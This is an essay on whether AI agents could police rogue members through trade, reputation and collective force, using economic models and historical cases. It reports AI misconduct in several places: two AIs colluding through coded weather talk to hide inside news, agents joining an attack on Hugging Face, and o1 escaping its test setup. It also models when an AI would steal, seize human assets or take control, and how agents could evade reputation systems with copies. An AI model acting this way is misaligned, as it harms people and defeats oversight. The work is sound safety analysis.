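# Can a society of AI agents restrain its rogue members through trade, trust and collective force?

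## What the proposal claims and where it came from

An AI agent is a software system that acts towards a goal, such as by placing orders, running code or negotiating with other programs, without a person approving each step. Most research on the safety of these systems is about how to train, test, confine or switch off a single agent. A smaller line of thought, with roots in the 1980s, is about whether a community of AI agents that work alongside and depend on one another could restrain a dangerous member, roughly as merchants, neighbours and police restrain human offenders.

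In a market where several thousand agents, working for different owners, buy and sell computing time, one agent might find a flaw in how sellers meter usage and start running its jobs on machines it hasn't paid for. The other agents can refuse to trade with it and warn agents that have not met it yet. They can also shut it out by force, which here means revoking its access keys, blocking its connections or retaking the machines it occupies.

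The thief represents a *rogue agent*, an AI agent that pursues its goals by breaking rules that the people or agents around it rely on, whatever its motive. An agent that steals processor hours to finish its owner's accounts sooner is therefore rogue, but an agent with an alarming goal isn't rogue unless it breaks such rules. The market represents a *society of agents*, meaning many AI agents that deal with one another repeatedly and aren't under a single command. Ten thousand agents that all obey one operator don't qualify, and neither do agents that meet only once.

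The opposite of such a society is a *singleton*, a single decision-maker with no rival able to check it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term, which can apply to a world government as well as an AI. If the thief in the market took over enough machines to overpower all the other agents together, it would be well on its way to becoming a singleton, and warnings or refusals to trade would have little effect on it.

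### The chain of steps

The claim that "the others would stop it" depends on five events happening in order: some agent notices the theft, news of it spreads, the thief's partners withdraw, a coalition forms against the thief, and the coalition wins.

Theft is hard to notice because the thief has reason to hide it. *WELCOME NEW PLAYERS*, a book chapter from the Foresight Institute, a Californian non-profit that favours decentralised approaches to technological risk, recounts an experiment by De Witt and colleagues. The researchers gave an AI bad inside news about Microsoft, forbade it to pass the news on, and allowed it to talk about the weather. When they asked it for investment advice, it replied with a remark about clouds on the horizon. Human readers could make little of this, but a second AI decoded the remark and gave investment advice to match. This is close to *collusion*, in which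 agents cooperate against the interests of those they ought to serve or protect. The chapter concedes that much of the stability of human civilisation depends on people being rather bad at faking their motives, and that AI agents may not be so bad at it.

Once someone notices that an agent has broken a rule, the news has to reach agents that can use it. An agent's *reputation* is what others know or believe about its past conduct and use to decide whether to deal with it. A bad reputation leads to a *boycott*, in which others refuse to deal with the offender. A boycott is one form of *sanction*, a penalty that others impose on an agent for breaking a rule. A boycott may be enough to ruin an agent that lives by trade, in which case no further steps are needed.

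The last two steps deal with a thief that can simply take what it needs. First, agents must form an *enforcement coalition*, a group that acts together against an offender. This is hard because of the *free-rider problem*, in which each agent gains from enforcement whether or not it contributes, and so prefers that others do the work. The coalition must then defeat the offender.

Suppose, hypothetically, that each of 1,000 agents has a 1 per cent chance of spotting the theft. If those chances are independent, the probability that at least one agent spots it is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99.99 per cent. If all 1,000 run on the same model and share the same blind spot, the probability stays at 1 per cent. This is a *correlated failure*, in which many agents go wrong together because they share a model, training or information. The odds also fall when several steps must all succeed. Five independent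 steps, each with a 90 per cent chance of success, will all succeed only about 59 per cent of the time.

The whole chain depends on two conditions. The first is a *balance of power*, a distribution of resources in which no agent or bloc can defeat the coalition that would form against it. This depends on how much power the agents that actually join the coalition hold. Suppose the thief controls a tenth of the market's computing power and, crudely, that computing power decides the fight. The others together have nine times as much, but if those who join the coalition hold only a twentieth of that, the thief wins. The Foresight Institute makes the balance a condition of its proposal. A small agent among many has an interest in upholding the rules because they let it draw on everyone else's work. When a single entity grows so large that the rest of the world isn't much bigger, the shared expectation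 of voluntary dealing can collapse.

The other condition is that agents agree to some extent on what counts as misconduct. Suppose the thief says the machines were idle and nobody had posted a rule against using them. Some agents will accept this and keep trading with the thief. The coalition may then never form, even though every agent saw what happened.

### Three strengths of the claim

People who propose that AIs police other AIs promise different things, and much of the disagreement about the idea comes from treating those promises as the same.

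The weakest version is *mutual protection*, in which the society protects its AI members from one another. In the market, the sellers get their machines back. This version is the most plausible because the victims are also the enforcers. But it doesn't rule out disaster for people, since the agents could strictly respect one another's property and still take everything humans own.

*Human protection* adds the claim that the society also protects humans. If the thief instead took computing time from a hospital's servers, and no other agent lost anything, the others would need some reason to boycott it. The law might bind them, humans might be valuable customers, or someone might have built the agents to care about humans.

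In the boldest version, which might be called *protection without safe design*, the society protects humans even though no agent in it was built to be safe. This is appealing because no one would have to solve the problem of giving a machine good goals. Yudkowsky (2001) tackled that problem in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, which describes the design features and cognitive architecture that would produce a benevolent AI. In his approach safety comes from inside the machine, whereas protection without safe design would make it depend entirely on the relations between machines.

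The Foresight Institute comes very close to asserting this version. It says that as long as future intelligences pursue their goals through voluntary dealings in a world of many powers, "we need not worry about their goal structure". In its view, an AI's drive to acquire resources or keep itself running does no harm if voluntary cooperation is the only way to satisfy it. But this argument depends mostly on somebody keeping the dealings voluntary, and once AIs are the strongest parties, the enforcers will mostly be other AIs.

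Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, drew the opposite conclusion from the same observation. Their paper surveys proposals for dealing with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at or above the human level across a wide variety of domains. They argued that even AGIs that gained power gradually would eventually hold a great deal of it, so humans and narrow AI tools could not police them alone. Some of the enforcers would have to be AGIs with values compatible with human ones, and somebody would first have to know how to build those. They therefore regarded mutual policing as a way of implementing safe design and doubted that it was an independent proposal.

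That seems right about protection without safe design as usually stated, though a defender could reply that an enforcer only needs to want the rule upheld, even if it doesn't care about the people it protects, just as a guard may work only for the wages. This reply works well enough for mutual protection among agents, because every agent that owns something wants theft punished. It extends to humans only if the rule that protects agents from theft also protects people, and if the agents could not easily replace it with one that leaves people out.

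### Where the idea came from

The Foresight Institute traces the idea to the engineer Eric Drexler, who reasoned in the 1980s that since institutions already control other institutions, "AI systems can control AI systems". It also quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI, who expected many AIs to stop the occasional bad actor, just as the collective force of mostly good humans contains the bad ones. Altman's analogy assumes that most AIs are good. It is an argument for protecting humans and doesn't support doing without safe design.

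The researcher Anders Sandberg gave an early talk on the subject, "Friendly Superintelligence", in 2001, the year Yudkowsky published his design. The Future of Humanity Institute, the former Oxford centre where Sandberg later worked, lists the talk under Extro5, a futurist conference held in San Jose on 15–17 June. Sotala and Yampolskiy summarise Sandberg's position in one sentence, apparently drawn from this talk. They report that relying only on legal and economic controls would be problematic in his view, but that a strategy that adds them to other approaches is more robust than one that leaves them out. This modest position makes trade and law one layer of protection among several, so it isn't a founding statement of the boldest version of the proposal.

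J. Storrs Hall, a writer on nanotechnology and machine ethics, went further. Sotala and Yampolskiy report that Hall wanted dealings between people and machines to be economic, "based on universal rules of property and reciprocity". Reciprocity here means that the same rules bind both sides and both gain from keeping them. This view is close to the economist Robin Hanson's preference for law over shared values. Hall also expected a great variety of AGIs, in which those designed to be moral or aligned with human interests would keep the unsafe ones in check. Some of the enforcers would therefore be safe by design. Yet Hall also thought that a community of AGIs trading with one another could improve rapidly as a group and leave humans behind. Such a community might keep protecting its own members while humans lost their protection.

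In 2012, Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt added a condition about power, proposing a community of AGIs of roughly equal intelligence that would police one another, so that if one began to misbehave the others could stop it. Sotala and Yampolskiy granted that such a community might detect and stop a runaway AI better than humans would. But they pointed out that whether an AI is too fast to stop depends on who is watching it, and that even a network a hundred times more intelligent than a human one might face a more sophisticated AI.

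The most ambitious statement of the idea comes from the computer scientist Mark Miller and his co-authors Peterson and Duettmann, who claim in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* that civilisation as a whole is already a superintelligence. The word usually means a single intellect that far outperforms the best human minds in practically every field, which excludes corporations and scientific communities. Peterson and colleagues use it more loosely. They argue that civilisation is vastly more intelligent than any individual, already contains both human and machine intelligences, and keeps getting better at solving problems. They say it has a tropism, a tendency to grow in certain directions, rather than a utility function, a single scale on which it ranks every outcome. To the extent that voluntary dealings drive civilisation, it tends, imperfectly, towards changes that leave some people better off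 by their own standards and nobody worse off. They advise strengthening this process rather than looking for a designed mind to replace it.

The Foresight Institute develops the picture with two models. One is seL4, a small operating-system core that enforces a few simple rules on the requests specialised programs make of one another, without containing those programs' knowledge. The other is the US Constitution, which sets institutions against one another because its framers did not trust any of them to have the right goals. The Institute also argues against the alternative, a singleton, on grounds that do not depend on the singleton's goals. If a nuclear-armed country believed that a rival's AI was about to take over the world, it would have a reason to strike first, even if it were wrong.

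Civilisation serves human interests, to the extent it does, because humans do the trading, voting and refusing. If AIs took over most of those roles, its track record would be much weaker evidence that it would keep serving those interests. Peterson and colleagues recognise this problem and ask whether civilisation would still serve human preferences once human skills have little or no economic value. They suggest a one-time, gradual distribution of tradeable rights to unclaimed resources in space, so that people would own capital in a fast-growing economy. The suggestion is odd, but it shows that in their scheme human welfare after the loss of wages depends on a property settlement as well as on AIs watching each other.

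They also think the watching has to be deliberately organised. In their account, only the enforcement mechanisms of other systems will limit an AGI loose in the world, and those mechanisms are no sounder than the computers they run on, so the authors treat good computer security as a prerequisite. For defence against advanced nanotechnology, they propose a "mutually-watching system of watchers" that would take physical action against any watcher that malfunctions. They write that this system would hold an effective monopoly of force, which is in tension with the aim of avoiding central power. Bostrom uses "singleton" broadly enough that a set of norms that effectively enforces itself across the whole world could be one too.

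### Why the question became practical

For years these arguments were about machines that nobody had built. In 2025 and 2026 companies began running large numbers of agents together, and people could observe how agents treated one another. Some of this behaviour was alarming. In July 2026, for example, hundreds of OpenAI agents joined an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face during a security evaluation. Researchers also began to design rules for such populations, as in *Distributional AGI Safety*.

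Many of these populations don't fit the definition of a society well. Their members are often copies of one model, run by one company and following its instructions. Sotala and Yampolskiy had warned that there might be no natural distinction between one AI spread over many machines and a collection of many AIs. A thousand copies that share their training may discipline a member that breaks the rules, or they may go along with the violation because each would have done the same.

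## How trade could restrain a rogue agent

Two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything. Eliezer Yudkowsky gives an example in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, though he doubts that trade will protect people from very powerful AIs. In the imaginary country of Freedonia, it takes 6 hours to make 10 hotdogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns. In Sylvania, either job takes 10 hours. If each country makes its own 30 hotdogs and 30 buns, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania works 50. If Freedonia instead makes 30 extra buns and trades them for 15 Sylvanian hotdogs, each country gets the same amount of food, but Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania works 45.

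The saving comes from specialisation. Freedonia could bake 2.25 buns in the time it takes to make one hotdog, while Sylvania could bake only 1.5. Sylvania therefore gives up fewer buns for each hotdog, even though its cooks are slower. Economists call this *comparative advantage*. Freedonia, the stronger party, saves one hour, or about 4 per cent of its work. It would lose only that hour if the trade ended, so the hour is the largest incentive trade can give it to behave honestly in any one round.

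### When robbery costs more than it pays

Suppose an agent in the market for computing time gains an amount g from trade in each period. The agent values a gain one period later at δ times the same gain now, where δ is its *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1. The value today of trading for ever, V, is this period's gain plus the discounted value of being in the same position next period. So V = g + δV, which gives V = g/(1 − δ).

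Now let L be the prize from predation, meaning everything the agent could take by robbing its partners once. If they refuse to deal with it ever again, the agent does at least as well by trading as long as

g/(1 − δ) ≥ L.

With g = 10 and a discount factor of δ = 0.9, trade is worth 100, so a prize of 150 would tempt the agent but a prize of 80 would not. If the agent were more patient, with δ = 0.95, trade would be worth 200 and even the prize of 150 would not tempt it.

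Both quantities on the left are easy to overestimate. The gain g includes only what the agent would lose if the relationship ended. If it can rob one supplier and buy from another the next day on nearly the same terms, g is the small difference between the two deals, which is why boycotts by third parties matter so much. The discount factor must also allow for the chance that the relationship ends anyway. If the agent's owner has a 10 per cent chance each period of switching it off for good, and the agent cares only about what it gains while running, a discount factor of 0.9 falls to 0.81. Trade is then worth about 53, so the agent gains more by taking the prize of 80.

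### Buying improvements instead of making them

An agent that could make everything for itself just as efficiently would have a g of zero, and the threat of losing its partners would not deter it. J. Storrs Hall gave a reason to think that even a very advanced AI would still need partners. In *Singularity, part 3*, a 2009 essay for the Foresight Institute, he argued that an AI that wants to become more capable should get a job.

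Hall estimated that 30,000 people in the United States worked in fields related to cognitive science. He assumed that together they improved models of the mind at the same exponential rate as computer chips improved under Moore's law. Each person then adds 0.00002 to the growth rate, so an AI with the ability of one researcher would hardly improve at all by working on itself. It would improve much more by working as an accountant and spending its salary on new hardware every year. If it got better at designing chips, Intel would too, so buying from Intel would still be the better deal. Hall thought this would hold even if the AI put all its income into self-improvement and the field needed only 1 per cent as many researchers as he had assumed.

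He also doubted that theft would change the result. He thought an AI running on stolen machines could probably devote no more than a tenth of them to basic research, though he didn't explain the figure.

The argument depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that the AI is about as good at improving AI as a single person. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, predicted that early human-level AIs would be secretaries and truck drivers rather than programmers. This now looks like a poor guess, since writing software was among the first jobs that companies gave to AI agents. Hall's answer for an AI with a rare technical skill is that it should sell that skill and buy the rest. But this relies on the second assumption, that the best improvements are for sale. *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* says the choice between trade and solitary self-improvement depends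 on which is faster, and points out that algorithmic progress may more naturally be kept secret than sold. An AI with a large secret lead in algorithms would have nobody to buy better ones from, though it might still need other people's chips and electricity.

Salib (2026) argues for a related conclusion in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, that most AIs able to improve themselves would have very good reasons not to. Neither argument rules out rapid improvement by a whole community. In a scenario Hall called fanciful, the 30,000 researchers build an AI that can do their work, start 30,000 copies of it, and resign, leaving their salaries to pay for the servers. If hardware and software each improve at the rate of Moore's law, the copies do the work of about 5 billion people after ten years. Hall regarded this as an upper limit because bottlenecks and diminishing returns would slow the improvement.

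Sotala and Yampolskiy add a corollary to Hall's argument, that a trading community of AIs could leave humans behind. Hall wrote in 2007 that unlimited self-improvement would take a community of AIs at the level of research scientists, which he found reassuring because it implied a slower start. His economics gives each AI a reason not to rob the market it buys from, but humans might have no part in that market, since the buyers and sellers could all be AIs.

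### Robbers with a reason to leave something behind

The economist Henry Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, models dealings between humans and a far stronger AI that gives no weight to human welfare. The AI wants zinc to make paperclips, and humans own the zinc. In the first case, humans can punish theft, for example by cutting the AI's electricity. The AI buys the zinc instead of stealing it as long as punishing theft would hurt humans less than tolerating it. Thompson then removes humans' power to punish and weakens their position case by case.

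In the first of these cases the AI can shrug off any sanction, but equally strong rivals control the neighbouring areas, and people can move part of their zinc production there. The AI can steal everything and earn S once. People then leave for good, and it collects only a small amount s in every later period. Or it can skim, taking a moderate amount T each period and leaving enough that people stay. Skimming for ever is worth T/(1 − δ), while stealing is worth S + δs/(1 − δ). Rearranging these, the AI prefers to skim when

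δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

If, hypothetically, S is 100, T is 30 and s is 10, the AI skims when its discount factor is at least 0.78. At a discount factor of 0.9, skimming is worth 300 and stealing is worth 190. At 0.7, skimming is worth 100 and stealing is worth about 123.

If s were zero, this would be the earlier condition with T in place of g and S in place of L. Here, though, the AI never trades, because in Thompson's ranking it earns less from honest purchase than from any kind of theft. Competition can therefore only get people an AI that steals less, and only if they have somewhere better to go. Thompson suggests that a rival might steal less because it needs little zinc, is more benevolent or is better at stealing. If the rivals are copies of the same model with the same goals, those differences mostly disappear. A mine also can't be moved, and an AI strong enough to ignore every government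 could presumably close the border.

Thompson accepts that point and next considers a case in which a single AI rules, or several collude, and nobody can leave. The monopolist still has what the economist Mancur Olson called an *encompassing interest*. Because it can take from everyone, it loses when everyone produces less. The condition for restraint is the same as before, except that T is now a tax and output falls after a theft because people have lost their reason to work. A patient AI might even bind itself to a fixed tax schedule to encourage production. Thompson extends this argument to enslavement, arguing that a patient owner would provide food, healthcare and education if these raised output. This is a very low standard of protection, and Thompson claims only that the outcome would fall short of catastrophe.

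The case for restraint through trade depends on the AI being patient. Thompson expects a digital mind to be patient because it has no natural lifespan and can keep backups. This leaves out what it could do with the zinc in the meantime. In Hall's scenario, the community's capacity multiplies by about 3.3 each year. An AI that could reinvest stolen resources at that rate would value a given amount next year at only 0.3 of the same amount today, and with the numbers above it would steal. Human output would have to grow at a similar pace for the tax to keep its value. A long life therefore doesn't guarantee patience in a fast-growing economy, the kind advanced AI seems most likely to produce.

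In Thompson's last case, the AI has no long-term stake. It has one opportunity to take what it can, perhaps because many other AIs have an equally weak claim to the same people. If people produce only enough for themselves, theft yields almost nothing, because the AI can't steal zinc that nobody has mined. It must then either ignore people or pay them in advance for a later delivery. It pays if β ≥ I/E, where E is its payoff from trade, I is its payoff from ignoring people, and β is its discount factor between payment and delivery. If trade brings 50 and ignoring people brings 40, it pays when β is at least 0.8. People deliver as promised because otherwise the AI would take what little they have.

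One attractive feature of this case is that it needs no solidarity among humans. Anyone who builds up a stock of zinc loses it, so each producer has a reason to hold back regardless of what the others do. But the game ends at delivery, so the AI can't take its payment back. In practice, the payment would have to be something people use up at once, such as a meal or a medical treatment. The AI in the game also can't threaten to kill people who refuse to mine. Thompson treats forced labour only under the long-lived monopolist, although an AI with one chance to profit would care even less about the workers' health.

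The order of Thompson's cases is also odd. He says human welfare worsens with each step, yet in his model people who trade on credit receive the highest payoff, while people under the monopolist take a loss in every period. The payoffs may not be comparable between cases, but if they are, people would do better with a strong AI that is passing through than with one that intends to stay.

### When the partner isn't worth keeping

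Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires enforcement, exit and patience to all fail together. But in every case where the AI is too strong to punish, it holds back because it wants something humans produce. In a footnote, he defends this assumption with comparative advantage. Even if the AI were better than people at mining zinc, its processing power might be more useful for designing nanomachines, so it would leave the mining to them.

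Comparative advantage implies that people could find work at some wage, but not that they could live on it. Sotala and Yampolskiy illustrate this with the economic historian Gregory Clark's account of British working horses, whose number peaked at 3.25 million in 1901. By 1924 the internal combustion engine had reduced that number to fewer than two million. Clark observed that there was always a wage at which all the horses could have stayed employed, but it was too low to pay for their feed. A person would be in the same position if their work were worth 3 a day to an AI, but their food, land and energy were worth 5 a day to the same AI in other uses.

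Unlike horses, people own things. According to Sotala and Yampolskiy, Robin Hanson replies to this kind of worry that humanity could "retire" on its accumulated wealth, which might be a small fraction of the world's total. Younger people could join together and rob pensioners, but they generally don't. Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher, expected that more efficient robots would squeeze humans out of existence if governments did nothing, and proposed taxation to support people for a long time. Either arrangement might work, but not because of trade. Pensioners are safe because other people uphold the law. A retired person supplies nothing that the AI would miss, so g is zero and any prize is tempting.

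People could lose their savings even if the law stayed intact and every trade respected property rights. Sotala and Yampolskiy point out that much smarter AIs could sell people addictive substances, or talk them into one bad bargain after another, until they had almost nothing left.

An AI might also get rid of its partner and keep the partner's assets. Sotala and Yampolskiy compare this to clearing a forest for housing, and note that the gains-from-trade argument assumes that AIs would have neither the will nor the opportunity to replace humans with better trading partners. Yudkowsky similarly points out that Europeans did not always find it more profitable to trade with Native Americans than to take their land, because the labour of the people living there was not necessarily worth more than the land. In his hotdog example, Freedonian workers settled on Sylvania's land could make in 26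 hours what takes Sylvanians 50.

In Thompson's model, production falls after a theft. But suppose the AI seizes the mine and runs it with robots, earning 40 per period instead of the 30 it collected in tax. With a discount factor of 0.9, taxing people is still worth 300, but seizure is now worth 100 at once plus 360 later, before paying for the robots. The AI gains if the robots cost less than 160. Patience protected people in each case where Thompson's AI was too strong to punish, but here it makes seizure more attractive, because a patient AI is more willing to make a large one-time payment for a permanently better workforce.

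Defenders can answer that replacement is expensive and that an AI's attention is scarce. This is a good reply while it remains true, which might be many years if robots prove difficult to build. It would fail once the AI could make simple machines that mine zinc more cheaply than people do, since they would take up little of its attention. Defenders can also say that a thief can't seize everything a partner provides. If it takes a warehouse, it can't easily take the knowledge and goodwill of the people who ran it. That would protect people whose skills AIs found hard to learn but do little for anyone else.

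Some people hope that AIs will leave humans alone because the solar system is so large. Yudkowsky replies that Earth receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light, so an AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors and left a gap for Earth would give up the same share of its energy as the French billionaire Bernard Arnault would of a $170 billion fortune by giving away $77. The sum is trivial to him, but that doesn't mean a stranger can expect to receive it. A stranger could sell him something for $77 only if he couldn't get the same thing for less elsewhere. The comparison rebuts the argument from size, but it doesn't show that an AI would place no value on people. It shows that an AI would need a reason other than the size of the solar system to leave them alone.

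These objections apply differently to AIs. An AI partner may stay productive long after human labour has lost its value, so the problem of wages is less severe. But an AI partner could be much easier to replace. If two agents run on the same model, one can take over the other's computers and run a copy of itself there without losing any skills, because both have the same ones. Trade protects a society of agents most when its members are good at different things and can't copy one another's abilities.

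### When the agent expects to win

An agent that takes control of everything no longer needs trade, because it controls whatever its partners could have supplied. Trying to take control can be worthwhile even if the attempt will probably fail. Suppose trade is worth 100 to the agent, total control is worth 10,000, and a failed attempt leaves it with nothing. On average, the agent gains by trying whenever its chance of success is above 1 per cent. Doubling the value of trade would only raise that threshold to 2 per cent. Lowering the agent's chance of success, which depends on the balance of power, would help much more.

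An agent with modest goals has less to gain from taking control. If controlling the world were only twice as good as trading, the agent would need better than even odds before it tried. Yudkowsky expects few agents like this, because companies earn more from AIs that pursue their tasks relentlessly and would replace any that did not. He cites a security test in which the software that OpenAI's o1 model was supposed to attack had failed to start. The model found a misconfigured control system on the host machine, started a fresh copy of the target, and had it print the answer. This is good evidence of persistence at an assigned task but weak evidence of any wish for control. Yudkowsky also warns that an AI with modest goals could build an ambitious one to serve it, if that were the easiest way to get what it wanted.

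The economist Joshua Gans gives a different reason for restraint. In Thompson's summary, an AI that wants all the world's resources may have to delegate acquiring them to other AIs, and it may hold back because it can't be sure of controlling those AIs. Thompson doesn't rely on this argument, since the AI he considers is strong enough to control any helper. A weaker AI would have to worry that the helpers it armed to seize resources would keep them.

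## How trust and reputation spread the cost of cheating

Suppose an agent buys computing time equally from twenty suppliers and robs one of them. The thief loses a twentieth of its trade if only the victim finds out, but may lose all of it if the victim warns the other nineteen and they believe the warning.

The trade condition in the previous section assumed that a thief loses all its partners for good. Suppose instead that it loses a share x of its future trade. Honesty brings g now and δg/(1 − δ) later. Theft brings L now and leaves a share 1 − x of the later sum. The agent does at least as well by staying honest when

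x ≥ (L − g) / (δg/(1 − δ)).

With g = 10 and δ = 0.9, an agent's future trade is worth 90. Stealing a prize of 80 would bring it 70 more than trading honestly this period, so the threat of lost trade deters the agent only if it expects to lose at least 70/90 of its future trade, or about 78 per cent. Losing one supplier in twenty would deter only thefts worth 14.5 or less. As before, even a complete boycott can't deter a theft worth more than 100.

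The share of its future trade that an agent expects to lose by stealing is usually smaller than the share of partners who disapprove of theft. This expected loss, x, is p times b, where p is the chance that the theft comes to light and b is the share of trade with partners who then honour the boycott. When p and b are both 90 per cent, the agent expects to lose 81 per cent and stays honest. If p falls to 80 per cent, the expected loss is 72 per cent and the agent gains by stealing. Slow news also reduces the loss. If a boycott is certain and complete but starts three periods late, the thief loses only 0.9³, or 73 per cent, of its future trade.

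### Why a bystander would join a boycott

A supplier that turns away a thief who robbed somebody else gives up a profitable sale. Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, explained why it might do so anyway. In their model, two honest traders earn 1 each, while a trader who cheats an honest partner earns more than 1 and the partner takes a loss. Traders change partners constantly. The rule is to deal honestly with everyone except a partner who broke the rule last time. Bystanders punish cheats because a trader who spares one has also broken the rule and will be cheated by its next partner. If a cheat earns 2 and the victim loses 1, a discount factor of one half is enough to keep everyone honest, even if no two traders meet often.

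This rule requires a lot of information, because a trader has to know what its partner did last time and whether that was a crime or a justified punishment. Milgrom and colleagues also showed that if traders never meet twice and know nothing of each other's past, the only equilibrium is for everyone to cheat at every opportunity. An equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour in which no trader would gain by being the only one to change.

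### Communities that keep no records

In theory, a community can sustain cooperation even if each member knows only its own experience, as Kandori (1992) showed with an example in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*. The mechanism is contagion, which Wolitzky (2022) explains in *Cooperation in Large Societies*, a survey of such models. A trader who has been cheated starts cheating everyone it meets, its victims do the same, and the cheating eventually reaches the trader who started it. The cheating spreads exponentially at first, so it takes only about twice as long to cross a society of a million as a society of a thousand.

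Contagion would be a bad way to police AI agents. It punishes everyone for one agent's theft, and it breaks down if a small fraction of members cheat whatever happens. An open society of AI agents would surely contain a few such members, because some would be broken or malicious. Wolitzky reports a theorem he proved with Takuo Sugaya, which shows that in a large enough anonymous population with such a fraction, average payoffs fall almost to the level of universal cheating, however patient the other members are. If one of those others decides to cheat all the time, the population behaves as if it had contained one more constant cheater from the start, which hardly changes how anyone acts. Every agent can reason this way, so nearly all of them cheat.

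Recognising one another doesn't help agents much if any given pair seldom meets. Each deal reveals one fact about one partner, so learning about a million agents takes about a million deals, and by then the penalty for cheating is too distant to matter. Gossip can solve this. If partners exchange opinions about every other member before each deal, the amount an agent learns per meeting grows with the size of the society, and cooperation becomes possible again. Software agents can exchange a list of a million names in seconds, which may be their biggest advantage over human traders, as long as the lists are accurate.

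Kandori's other main result is that a community can achieve any mutually beneficial outcome without gossip if each member carries a label, such as a reputation, membership or licence, and somebody revises the labels systematically. The hard part in practice is deciding who revises the labels and giving members a reason to believe them.

### A judge who keeps the record

Milgrom and colleagues' answer was a private judge, modelled on those who settled disputes between merchants at the medieval Champagne fairs. Before a deal, each trader pays the judge a fee to learn whether its partner has any unpaid judgments. If either trader has one, or has failed to ask, the two don't trade honestly. A trader who has asked and is then cheated can complain, at its own expense, and the judge awards damages. No police collect the damages, but the cheat pays them because an unpaid judgment would keep others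 from trading honestly with it again.

The design also eases the free-rider problem in checking records, because a trader who doesn't check can't complain later.

One of the paper's numerical examples shows how high the system's costs can be before it fails. An honest deal earns 1 and cheating earns 7. A query costs 1/3, a complaint costs 3, half of any damages are lost in the transfer, and the discount factor is 0.9. A judgment that costs the cheat 6 cancels its extra gain and gives the victim 3, just enough to cover the complaint. If the cheat refused to pay, it would lose future trade worth 2/3 per period, or 6 in total after discounting, so it is just willing to pay. If the query fee were slightly higher, it would refuse.

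The judge may also be dishonest and threaten to invent an unpaid judgment against a trader unless the trader pays a bribe. Milgrom and colleagues found that traders can resist this if they expect anyone who pays once to face the same demand again. The traders then refuse to pay and stay away from the judge, so the judge loses its fee. With the costs above, the paper's condition for this holds only if cheating earns no more than about 6.3, so the example that just passes the first test fails this one. Milgrom and colleagues thought the hardest abuse to prevent would be a judge taking money to hide a real judgment. The operator of a reputation registry for AI agents would regularly face that temptation.

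### What medieval merchants actually did

The two most famous historical cases of enforcement by reputation are both disputed. Milgrom and colleagues called their model a stylisation, but they also described a merchant code as governing most European commerce by the end of the eleventh century. Kadens, in *The Medieval Law Merchant*, calls the usual story a myth and argues that medieval trade had little room for a specialised law and merchants had little need for one.

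The other case is that of the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants who did business around the Mediterranean in the eleventh century. A merchant who sent goods abroad had to trust an agent there to sell them honestly. The economic historian Avner Greif argued that the traders kept agents honest through a coalition whose members would all refuse to employ anyone who had cheated one of them. Edwards and Ogilvie (2011), in *Contract enforcement, institutions, and social capital*, replied that none of the examples offered as evidence shows that a coalition existed, and that the traders used courts to enforce their agreements.

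Greif had already answered an earlier version of their argument in *Contract Enforcement and Institutions among the Maghribi Traders* (2008), using a quantitative analysis of the surviving sources. He concluded that the legal system played only a marginal role, and objected that his critics kept citing legal actions that had nothing to do with trade. In a later reply, *The Maghribi traders*, he complained that his critics cited one legal case 13 times, under nine different descriptions, in the 16 footnotes they used to show reliance on courts.

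If Greif's count is right, the evidence for courts is weaker than it looks, though that doesn't prove the coalition existed. Edwards and Ogilvie accept that some traders formed a network of trusted associates that helped enforce contracts, so both sides agree that reputation played a part. They disagree about whether reputation could enforce contracts without courts, as it would have to in a society of agents with no legal system.

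### When a new name costs nothing

A medieval merchant with a bad name had to move to a place where nobody knew him, but a software agent can register a new account. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 1999 draft, published 2001) analyzes how this harms everyone else.

In their model, strangers meet at random and can see the full history of any name. If names are permanent, punishing anyone who misbehaved in the previous period is enough to make cooperation nearly complete. If players can change names freely, they can cheat, take a new name and enjoy the trust that newcomers receive. The solution is to stop trusting newcomers, who must cooperate with established players even though those players are sometimes allowed to cheat them. These "dues" give players a reason to keep a clean record, because anyone who abandons it is treated as a newcomer again.

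If a fraction r of players leaves each period and new ones replace them, the average payoff under this arrangement is about 1 − r/(2 − r), where 1 means full cooperation. The community loses about 5 per cent of the full-cooperation payoff when turnover is 10 per cent, and about 14 per cent when it is 25 per cent. Companies can start and retire AI agents by the hour, so the loss could be towards the upper end of this range.

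In a large population, newcomers would hardly ever benefit from a gentler rule that distrusted them only after someone had cheated, because somebody cheats or makes a mistake in almost every period. Punishing newcomers who have done nothing wrong seems wasteful, but Friedman and Resnick proved that no equilibrium does significantly better than dues when names are free and mistakes sometimes happen.

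### Copies, swapped models and fake reviewers

Taking a new name to escape a bad record benefits an AI agent even more than a person, who would leave behind contacts and perhaps a profession. A copy of the agent loses only the record and keeps every skill and, if its owner wishes, every memory.

Copies can also share a good record. *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning to Succeed* (2025), a paper on future labour markets for AI, treats reputation as a belief about an agent's type that others update after each job. It also points out that an agent can do many jobs at once because its owner can replicate it. A record of a thousand jobs reveals a lot about the model that did them, but a thousand copies can also steal before the first complaint arrives. In the earlier example, two copies that each take 80 in the same period gain 160 and risk losing future trade worth only 90,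 so even a total boycott would not deter them.

A reputation can stay the same while the agent behind it changes. An owner might build a good name with a careful, expensive model and then replace it with a cheaper or more ruthless one. When a human business sells its name, the staff and premises usually give customers some clue. A model swap can be invisible from outside, so buyers would go on trusting a record that a different model earned.

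The record may be false. If accounts are free, a seller can open a hundred of them and review itself. Genuine reviewers also have reasons to lie. Wolitzky describes evidence that eBay sellers in 2006 and 2007 retaliated against buyers who left bad ratings, which would discourage a cheated buyer from complaining. In 2008 eBay stopped letting sellers leave bad ratings for buyers. AI agents could trade good ratings much faster than people can, and agents that run on the same model might favour one another without any agreement.

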